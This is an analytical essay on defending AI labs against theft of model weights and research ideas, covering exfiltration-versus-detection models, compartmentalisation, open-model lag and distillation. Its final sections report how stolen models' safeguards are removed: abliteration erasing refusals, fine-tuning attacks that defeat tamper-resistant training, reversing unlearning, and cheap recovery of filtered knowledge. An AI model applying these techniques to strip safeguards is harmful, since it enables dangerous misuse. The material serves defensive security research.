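Ross and Pillitteri advised organisations to choose measures from all three parts, because a defence that relies on only one would be unbalanced. That is good advice for most organisations, but an AI lab has reason to give resiliency less weight, at least against theft.

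### What eviction does not fix

Microsoft says its blue team responds to an intrusion by gathering evidence, raising the alarm, working out how far the intruder got, containing or evicting the intruder, and recovering. These steps end most of the harm from many attacks. A company hit by ransomware can restore its files from backups, and one whose passwords were stolen can issue new ones. But copying a lab's model weights leaves the original intact, so the lab would have nothing to restore after a theft. Even if it carried out every step perfectly, the thief would still have the model.

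Resiliency fits theft even less well. Ross described it to Nextgov as the ability to absorb an attack and have the system keep operating, "even if it's not in a perfect state". A lab could meet that standard on the day someone stole its best model, because the theft would not interrupt its service. The burglar in Ross's analogy also takes things away, so the owner can see what is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

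NIST SP 800-172 began as a set of measures for keeping information confidential, and its damage-limiting part explicitly covers undetected intrusions. But it was written for collections of government documents, where a spy who gets a tenth of the collection still lacks the rest. The value of stolen model weights is closer to all or nothing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

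A lab therefore limits the damage differently for weights than for ideas. It protects its weights mainly by making it less likely that a thief finishes copying them. Because it has many separate research ideas, it can also limit how many of them a thief gets.

### Still copying, or already gone?

"Assume breach" can mean assuming that an attacker is inside but has not finished copying, or that the attacker already has a copy. These assumptions require different work, and people who use the phrase often do not say which they mean.

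While the attacker is still copying, the lab can stop the theft by slowing the copying, noticing it and cutting the connection. Nearly all the measures in NIST's documents are useful at this stage, but only if the lab has them in place before the attacker starts.

If a copy of the model has leaked, none of these measures protects it. The lab has to ask which of its safeguards would still work on a stranger's computer. Account bans and monitoring users' questions would not, so a lab that relies on them to prevent a dangerous use should plan as if that use were possible. It should also decide who would need a warning and what they could do with it.

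Usually a lab can't tell whether an intruder has already copied its model. Intruders good enough to do this unnoticed leave little evidence, and Plunkett expected the best attackers to "go unnoticed on our networks". It therefore makes sense to prepare for both possibilities. Slowing down today's intruder is worthwhile even if last year's succeeded, because the lab will have a newer model to protect.

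### Giving an intruder less to take

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Each extra copy is another target, and attackers will look for the least protected one. RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommended keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops, from its second security level up. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI labs from the strongest states, said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware, and expected labs to phase this out.

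It also helps a great deal to give fewer people access and to require two of them to act together, which NIST calls dual authorisation. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees whom the lab trusts with 98% confidence each, there is a 64% chance that at least one is untrustworthy. If copying the weights takes two people, the lab is at risk only if at least two of the 50 are untrustworthy, and the chance of that is 26%. With ten employees, the chance is 18% if one can act alone and 1.6% if it takes two. These figures assume that the employees' trustworthiness is independent and, pessimistically, that any two untrustworthy employees would find each other. They also leave out hackers who steal an honest employee's login.

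A decoy is a file or machine with no real use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder or an employee who reached it by mistake. Ross and Pillitteri want decoys to attract attackers, deflect them from real systems and let defenders study them. They also suggest deceiving attackers about whether the information they are taking is genuine. A lab could place several plausible weights files next to the real one. A thief could then waste months copying the wrong file, which would give the lab that time to notice. This only works if the thief doesn't know about the decoys, and the Claude Code leak exposed a similar defence that Anthropic had built.

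A lab can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues call strict limits on outgoing data one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and credit a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt. But a popular service has to send out a lot of data. On their estimates, 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day together receive about 2.4×10^13 bits a day, which is nearly the size of the full model in their example. A limit that allows this much traffic is therefore loose. The limit can be much tighter for an unreleased model, which only the lab's own staff use and which is often the one most worth stealing.

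### The race between copying and detection

Brown and colleagues put the contest between thief and defender into a simple model. They assume that an intruder has already taken over a server that runs the AI model and has to get the weights out over the network, hidden in the service's normal traffic. The number of days this takes is

T = compressed size of the weights ÷ amount of hidden data that can leave each day.

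They then assume that the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the intruder every day. The thief succeeds only by staying undetected for all T days, so

chance of success = (1 − p)^T.

In one analysis, a model roughly the size of GPT-4 has an assumed compressed size of 9×10^11 bits. If the service sends only text, an estimated maximum of 4.8×10^9 hidden bits could leave each day, so stealing the whole model would take about 188 days at that maximum rate. With an assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, the thief has an 83% chance of success. Raising the daily chance of detection to even 1% would reduce the thief's chance to 15%.

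The next table extends the calculation to a defender who also reduces the hidden outflow.

| Daily chance of detection | Outflow as estimated (188 days) | Outflow halved (375 days) | Outflow cut to a tenth (1,875 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 69% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 2% | Practically zero |

Cutting the outflow to a tenth helps as much as making detection ten times as likely, because the thief's chance depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, so a lab can choose whichever is cheaper. Doing both is much better than doing only one, as the bottom right of the table shows.

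The 0.1% is a guess, and Brown and colleagues call it highly situational. Real intrusions provide a rough check. If spies go undetected for a median of about four months, as in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and the daily chance of detection is constant, that chance is about 0.6%, and a thief who needs 188 days succeeds about a third of the time. The median leaves out spies who were never caught, so this estimate overstates the defenders' chances. However, a lab can watch a few servers that do one predictable job far more closely than an ordinary company can watch its whole network.

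The type of service matters even more. Brown and colleagues estimate that if the average user also receives one picture a day, a thief could smuggle out about 50 times as much hidden data. The theft would then take less than four days instead of 188, and even with a 1% daily chance of detection, the lab would catch the thief only about 4% of the time. They propose keeping the servers that hold the weights separate from those that put together pictures and sound for users, and limiting the data that passes between them.

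Another defence is to check that the model's answers are the ones it should have given. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had a separate, trusted server recompute how likely each word was, given the question and the random numbers that the original server was supposed to use. An answer altered to carry hidden data doesn't match these calculations well. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the method slowed hidden theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, they estimated that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

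That is a large gain, but it only helps if the lab is likely to detect the theft within those 200 days. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 200 days still succeeds 82% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a very slow theft may not be worth finishing, because the model could have lost its value by then. They also warn that an attacker could take over thousands of servers, copy a small piece of the model from each and finish before anyone can react. A lab needs automatic cut-offs to stop such an attack, because an investigation would take too long.

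The race model leaves out a good deal. It covers only theft over the network, not theft by an employee who walks out with a storage drive. In the model, the daily chance of detection is the same however fast the thief copies, although Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity might attract more attention. They also chose a compressed size so small that the stolen model might be worse than the original, and stealing a better copy would take longer.

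The most misleading assumption is probably that each day brings an independent chance of catching the thief. If a lab's sensors cannot detect a certain kind of theft, they will miss it on day 100 just as they did on day one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab has such a blind spot, and otherwise it has a 2% chance of catching the thief each day. The average daily chance of detection is still 1%, but the thief's chance of success over 188 days is 51%, compared with 15% in the simple model.

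Looking for blind spots may therefore be worth more than improving sensors that already work, and exercises like Microsoft's are a good way to find them. A lab could have its red team try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the real weights. If the blue team caught three of ten such attempts that each lasted 30 days, the daily chance of detection would be about 1.2%, and the lab could replace its current guess with that measurement. A foreign intelligence service might be better at smuggling out data than the lab's own red team.

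### Protecting ideas that fit in a conversation

These measures do little to protect algorithmic insights, which include ideas about how to train a model, improve it after the main training and run it more cheaply. An idea that fits in a few lines takes no time to copy, and a limit on outgoing data will not stop an employee from explaining it in conversation. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted RAND's earlier scale for weights to these insights.

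The RAND study lists 44 ways to steal such ideas. It carries over 38 from the weights study and adds six: coaxing information out of staff, recruiting or exploiting former employees, watching or listening from outside the building, doing so from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks ideas. Five of the six are fairly traditional human spying. The experts RAND consulted ranked such threats highest. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

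Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect, so a lab can't count on its best ideas being too complicated to steal easily. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

RAND's central recommendation is compartmentalisation. Nevo's example of 50 employees shows why it helps. If all 50 know everything, there is a 64% chance that everything leaks. If the lab instead divides them into five groups of ten, and each group knows a different fifth of its secrets, the chance that something leaks is still 64%. But the chance that any particular fifth leaks is 18%, and the chance that everything leaks is about one in 5,000.

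That result is fragile. If five of the 50 are directors who know everything, the chance of losing everything is about 10%. An AI coding assistant that can read every team's files raises the same problem, and RAND warns that such tools might show compartmentalised information to people who aren't authorised to see it. Compartments also can't divide an idea that fits in one sentence, though they can reduce the number of people who hear it.

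Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A lab can choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. To show how the levels differ, they follow one request through a fictional company. Its training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing, and Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

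| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What a thief in the data team's systems could get |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| 1 | Chen opens the training team's files, as any employee can | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary | The summary |
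| 3 | Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without its techniques; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind | The summary, with a risk of triggering an alarm by asking for more |
| 4 | Two people must approve; the summary carries a mark unique to its recipient, and each team's data has its own encryption keys | The summary, in a copy that investigators can trace |
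| 5 | The teams work in separate secure buildings, and Chen does not know who is on the other one; two people carry the summary across | The summary; the recipe would take a separate operation against people or a building |

Level 2 brings the biggest improvement for this request and takes almost no effort. Because a manager asked what Chen needed to know, the thief gets a summary instead of the recipe. But level 2 relies on people's discipline, and the higher levels mostly protect against someone determined to get around it.

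Level 4 also includes "canary traps", which are slightly different versions of a secret document given to different people. If one version turns up elsewhere, the lab knows who had it. The altered details must be harmless, or a researcher might waste an expensive training run on a false setting. A canary trap also works only if the lab sees the stolen version, so it would not reveal a leak to a foreign lab that quietly used the recipe.

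### The cost to research

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet them. Level 3 adds formal classification, closer monitoring of employees and a ban on using personal devices for research. Staff would notice these changes, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. Level 4 restricts foreign travel, allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, forbids coding assistants that send data to outside companies, and requires staff with access to the most sensitive ideas to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At level 5, nobody works on the protected ideas from home, people in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment, and some staff might have to live on site.

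Dr. Chen's request makes compartmentalisation look easier than it is, because a summary was enough. Research often depends on someone noticing that a finding in one area solves a problem in another, and that person has to have heard of both. Nobody can count the ideas a lab would miss by keeping its researchers in separate compartments. RAND acknowledges the problem at level 5, calling the rule against belonging to several compartments "particularly challenging".

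Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Thiergart also said that government security clearances take too long for the industry, and that much of its technical staff, perhaps including people it could not replace, are not US citizens. RAND's level 5 would limit the most sensitive ideas to people cleared under a single country's system, so a lab that applied this rule strictly could lose some of the researchers who came up with those ideas.

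RAND's experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive but necessary to stop the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. People from traditional cybersecurity tended to doubt the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so RAND's account of the threats is better grounded than its account of how the defences would affect a lab's work. Nobody seems to have tested the higher security levels at a real AI lab.

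On this evidence, a lab has little excuse for stopping below level 2, and level 3 looks worthwhile for any lab with ideas that a competitor or a state would pay for. Levels 4 and 5 make most sense for a small number of ideas, such as those that would make a model much more dangerous or that would stay useful for years. RAND notes that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks, which would not justify moving researchers into a sealed building.

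The lab has to make that choice early because secure buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange. A lab that waits for evidence of a spy will have to work without them.

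## How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

A thief can keep a stolen model indefinitely, but the advantage it gives wears off. Once an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is as capable as the stolen one, the thief can do little that other people can't do for free. In 2026, open-weight models typically took four to eight months to match a closed model, although estimates disagree. A thief who takes a model before its release keeps the advantage for longer.

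Once an open model matches the stolen one, the theft stops causing extra harm, which is the harm a lab can prevent by guarding its weights. The danger to the public continues. If the stolen model is good at attacking software, an open model with the same skill makes that ability available to far more people.

### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates count the months between an open model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached its score. By this method, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

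Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it estimated in October 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports longer lags. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. In its statistical model, the gap between the two sets the chance that the model solves the task, and 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

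DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public mathematics tests. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 sets of tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain, because a thief wants the model for real work.

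The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model six months behind closed models in general ability, but only four months behind in its ability to attack computer systems. For the same skill, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026) reported Epoch AI's figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

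| Estimate | Open models compared | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattack | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, shows how much the gap between models can vary by skill. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported its results on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run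 code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A stolen American model would have had almost no scarcity value for web design that month but a good deal for breaking into computers, so a lab should plan around the skill that could do the most harm.

### Looking forward instead of back

These estimates all measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. But a lab whose newest model has just been stolen needs to know how long open models will take to match that model. If the newest closed models have made a sudden leap, the wait could be longer than the measured lag. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

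Epoch AI's scores allow a rough forward estimate. Open models gained about five points in under five months, from DeepSeek-V3.2's 146.5 in December 2025 to Kimi K2.6's 151.6 the following April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. At the same pace, open models would need about seven more months to reach that score, compared with Epoch AI's backward-looking average of four. The scores have error margins of several points, so it could easily take five or ten months.

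There is also one real case, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected this to happen. But outside evidence supports their main point. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 had still not quite reached Mythos Preview's overall level.

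When planning, a lab can reasonably assume that a stolen model's dangerous cyber skills will stay valuable for six months after the model's release. It should also check that its plans would still work if that period were only four months.

### Stealing a model before its release

The lag is measured from a model's release, but labs have their models before then. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, points out that the models behind the major chatbots are used internally for months before release. Suppose a lab tests a model for three months after training ends, and open models catch up six months after its release. A thief who copies the model on the day training ends has nine months before open models catch up, while one who copies it four months after release has two.

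AI Frontiers argues that a country trying to move from close follower to leader would have to steal internal models, because by the time it had stolen a released one, the lab would already be using a better one. Internal models may also be good enough at AI research to help the thief build the next model. If a lab never releases its best research model, outsiders can't easily tell when open models have caught up with it.

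Falling running costs let a thief get more work out of a stolen model for the same money, but they also make open models a cheaper substitute. AISI priced a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated company network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those were mostly list prices, so someone running a stolen copy of Opus might pay less than $85, and V4 Pro did not get as far into the network. Still, a criminal might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model at a small fraction of the price. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Once that happens, a gang has little reason to run a stolen model that needs a rack of servers.

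### How many chips does a thief need?

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants to do with it. The following estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and its chip speed and prices are assumptions.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). A stolen model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes if stored at one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters would take at least 20 chips. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, so 32 chips, or four ordinary AI servers, is more realistic. At $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $70,000 a month.

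If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, those 32 chips could process nearly three billion tokens a day, enough for more than two dozen attempts like AISI's.

Suppose a state wants to offer the model to 100 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. They would use a trillion tokens a day, or nearly 12 million a second. At the same speed, this takes about 12,000 chips, or perhaps twice as many to cope with busy hours. That is several hundred times as many as a gang needs.

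Using the model to speed up AI research falls in between. Running ten thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would take about 500 chips. But AI research also involves training models to test ideas, and those experiments could take many thousands more chips.

Restricting chip sales could therefore slow a state's use of a stolen model, but would hardly affect a gang's. It might not slow a country that already serves its own models to 100 million people, because that country could run the stolen model on the same chips instead.

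### Why ideas age differently

Open models overtake a stolen model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. If a method cuts the cost of training by 30%, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on training saves $300 million each year. The advantage over other labs lasts until they learn the method too or someone finds a better one.

Z.ai's recent models show how much training methods can add without a new base model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and attributed all the gains to expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and artificial practice environments. Z.ai reported a 50% improvement on its own coding test. GLM-5.2 weights stolen in June would have been outdated by autumn, but someone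 who stole the new training recipe could have applied it to a different model and then to that model's successor.

Ideas vary much more than models in how long they stay valuable. Some help for only a few weeks, as RAND noted, but the attention mechanism central to the 2017 transformer is still in use. When a lab decides how closely to guard an idea, it can't always tell how long the idea will be useful. A leaked idea can also reduce the value of models the lab has not yet built, because competitors who know it will catch up with those models sooner.

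### Distillation, a rival route

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities without taking its weights. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A competitor can distill a developer's model by opening accounts, sending large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from,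 and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of getting the extracted data.

The advisory presents the agencies' case without replies from the companies, and some of its details are odd. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. The advisory also claims that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July, so it was publicly available for less than four weeks before Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot could have used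 Fable 5 data late in training, but could hardly have used it as the foundation for Kimi K3.

These problems don't refute the general accusation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The extent is unclear, and both the agencies and the committee have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as derived from American work.

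Distillation gives the copier less than theft does. It normally can't start until the model is released, because the copier needs access to it. The copier also needs a capable model of its own to train, and that model learns only from the answers the copier collects. American developers put safeguards on their public models that block much of the work of building attacks, so the copier would collect few good examples of that work. Stealing the weights also gives the thief the model's skill at building attacks.

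That may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The Decoder thought its weak performance on cyberattacks supported the distillation allegations. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. But Moonshot may have trained it less on attacking software. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet its GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks. If distillation leaves a gap in dangerous skills, a company can evidently fill it with its own training.

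Developers may also find it hard to stop others from distilling their models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move one model's reasoning to another and could have made distillation cheaper.

If distillation accounts for much of the speed at which open models catch up, blocking it would slow them down and keep stolen weights valuable for longer. Competitors who could no longer copy a model by training on its answers would also have more reason to steal it, so a lab that blocks distillation should expect more attempts to steal its weights.

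### A worked timeline

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in month 0. A spy copies the weights in month 2, the lab releases the model in month 3, and open models catch up in month 9. For seven months, the thief's copy can do things that no open model can. The lab discovers the theft in month 6, four months after it happened, which is about the median time that espionage intrusions go undetected.

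Suppose also that outside defenders need five months to prepare, for example by using the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

| Defensive work begins | Work ends | Exposed months, out of seven | Protected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0, when training ends | Month 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Month 2, on the day of the theft | Month 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Month 6, when the lab discovers the theft | Month 11 | 7 | 0 |

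Starting repairs in month 0 leaves three exposed months, while starting on discovery leaves all seven. In the second case, the repairs also continue for two months after everyone else has the same capability. Those two months may be the worst, because any criminal can download an equivalent model while the repairs are unfinished.

Each repair helps as soon as it is made, so a defender who starts in month 6 would still gain something before open models catch up in month 9. But to finish by then, defenders have to start before month 4, so the lab would have to discover the theft within two months. If the lab starts the work in month 0 and nobody steals the model, the repairs are still useful when open models catch up.

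## Which safeguards survive the theft of the weights?

Once someone has stolen a model, its developer can rely only on safeguards that work on computers it doesn't control. That rules out customer checks, input filters and monitoring, which run as separate software on the developer's own servers.

Some safeguards are part of the weights, so they are copied along with them. Trained refusals are the most common. A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, try to remove it afterwards, or train the model to resist tampering. Encryption can make a stolen file useless without its key, and a watermark can show where a copy came from.

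Most research on durable safeguards is about open-weight models. A company that publishes a model has much the same problem as a lab whose model is stolen, since strangers can alter the weights however they like. But the company can publish a weakened version and keep the full one, while a thief takes whatever is on the servers. A safeguard in the weights therefore helps against theft only if the lab's working copy has it.

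### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

A thief can cheaply fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, but may not need fine-tuning at all. In many models, refusal depends largely on one pattern in the network's internal activity, and an attacker can edit the weights to erase that pattern, a technique called abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests this on an ordinary model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Simply asking had a success rate of 13% on one set of harmful requests and 5% on another. Abliteration raised those rates to 85% and 97%.

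Tamper-resistant training is supposed to make refusals survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training, measures how harmful the model has become after each one, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would still refuse. Another method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that any training step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse, which should leave the attacker with a broken model.

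SEAM and TAR were both designed to resist fine-tuning, and both leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Kuo and Smith's team found that abliteration could often extract it. On the first set of requests, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variations of the attack worked. But ten well-chosen variations achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average. The protected models also tended to follow ordinary instructions less well.

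Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands. In each step, the attacker runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but even the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. In its own stress tests, defences added after the main training mostly failed.

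### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning means altering a finished model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific skill. A common method, RMU, trains the model until text about the unwanted subject produces little but noise in its internal activity, while its activity on other text stays much the same. If unlearning worked, a lab could wait until tests found a dangerous ability and then remove it.

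In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove one ability, leave related abilities intact and withstand an attack. They used models with up to eight billion parameters and, for safety, tried to remove harmless abilities, such as recalling geography facts and programming in Perl. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

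Some of the facts were still in the model after the deepest edits. It was much worse at picking the right answer to complete a sentence, but when the researchers asked it to judge each candidate answer with a yes or no, it ranked the right one first every time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise concludes that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge rather than remove it. It cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

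The model's Perl skill also came back quickly. Editing a single layer removed roughly half or more of it without measurably harming the model's skill in two other programming languages, Python and Bash. But in all five runs, fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill.

Proud and Fram found that rounding a model's weights can undo a gentle edit meant to remove an ability. Labs often train with precise numbers and then round them to save memory when running the model. A lab that tests the precise version may therefore think it has removed an ability that is still present in the file on its servers.

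### Filtering the training data

The most durable approach so far is to delete text about a dangerous subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. The stricter version deleted everything flagged. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

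The researchers tested the models on exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance on the question format hardest to guess, and showed no measurable loss of general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

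*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. A model with a trillion parameters is about 145 times as large. If it needed the same amount of text, the attack would cost around $7,000, which a criminal gang could still afford.

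That estimate assumes that the thief already has suitable text, which may be the harder part. O'Brien's team used an existing collection from a project that cost over $200,000, including the accompanying exam questions. They suggested that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help, and that dangerous text would be harder to collect than their harmless substitute. Filtering therefore protects a stolen model mainly from thieves who don't have the filtered-out text and couldn't judge its quality.

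Maiwald and colleagues showed that filtering training data can be undone when the missing data is easy to get. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. This made models with up to three billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80. The protection was also uneven. In one test of the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a loss for only one family of viruses.

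It is unclear whether filtering will work better or worse on frontier models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered model was slightly worse at biology but not at unrelated subjects. Undoing the filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing the unlearning method RMU.

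But Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training to recover. Maiwald's team found the opposite for predicting protein sequences. These models are small by 2026 standards, so neither trend is strong evidence about a model hundreds of times as large.

A lab also has to decide on filtering before training, when it can't yet test what the model will be able to do. *DETER* (2026) explores a related option with the same drawback. During training, it uses the text that filtering would remove to make the finished model harder to fine-tune on the subject of that text.

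### When the thief supplies the missing text

Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to read and reason, so a thief can put a scientific paper into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did badly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the abstract.

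Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. This made the models worse at using the abstracts, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien's team noted that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, so can a person, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for models as weak as theirs, but a frontier model could add much more by combining dozens of papers, identifying what they leave out, and helping when an experiment fails. Filtering is therefore probably least useful for the models most worth stealing, at least when the missing facts are in print.

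This weakness could also let a lab give dangerous knowledge only to trusted users. O'Brien's team suggested that a developer could train a model without that knowledge and store the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could search. Someone who stole the weights would still have to steal the database or build their own.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

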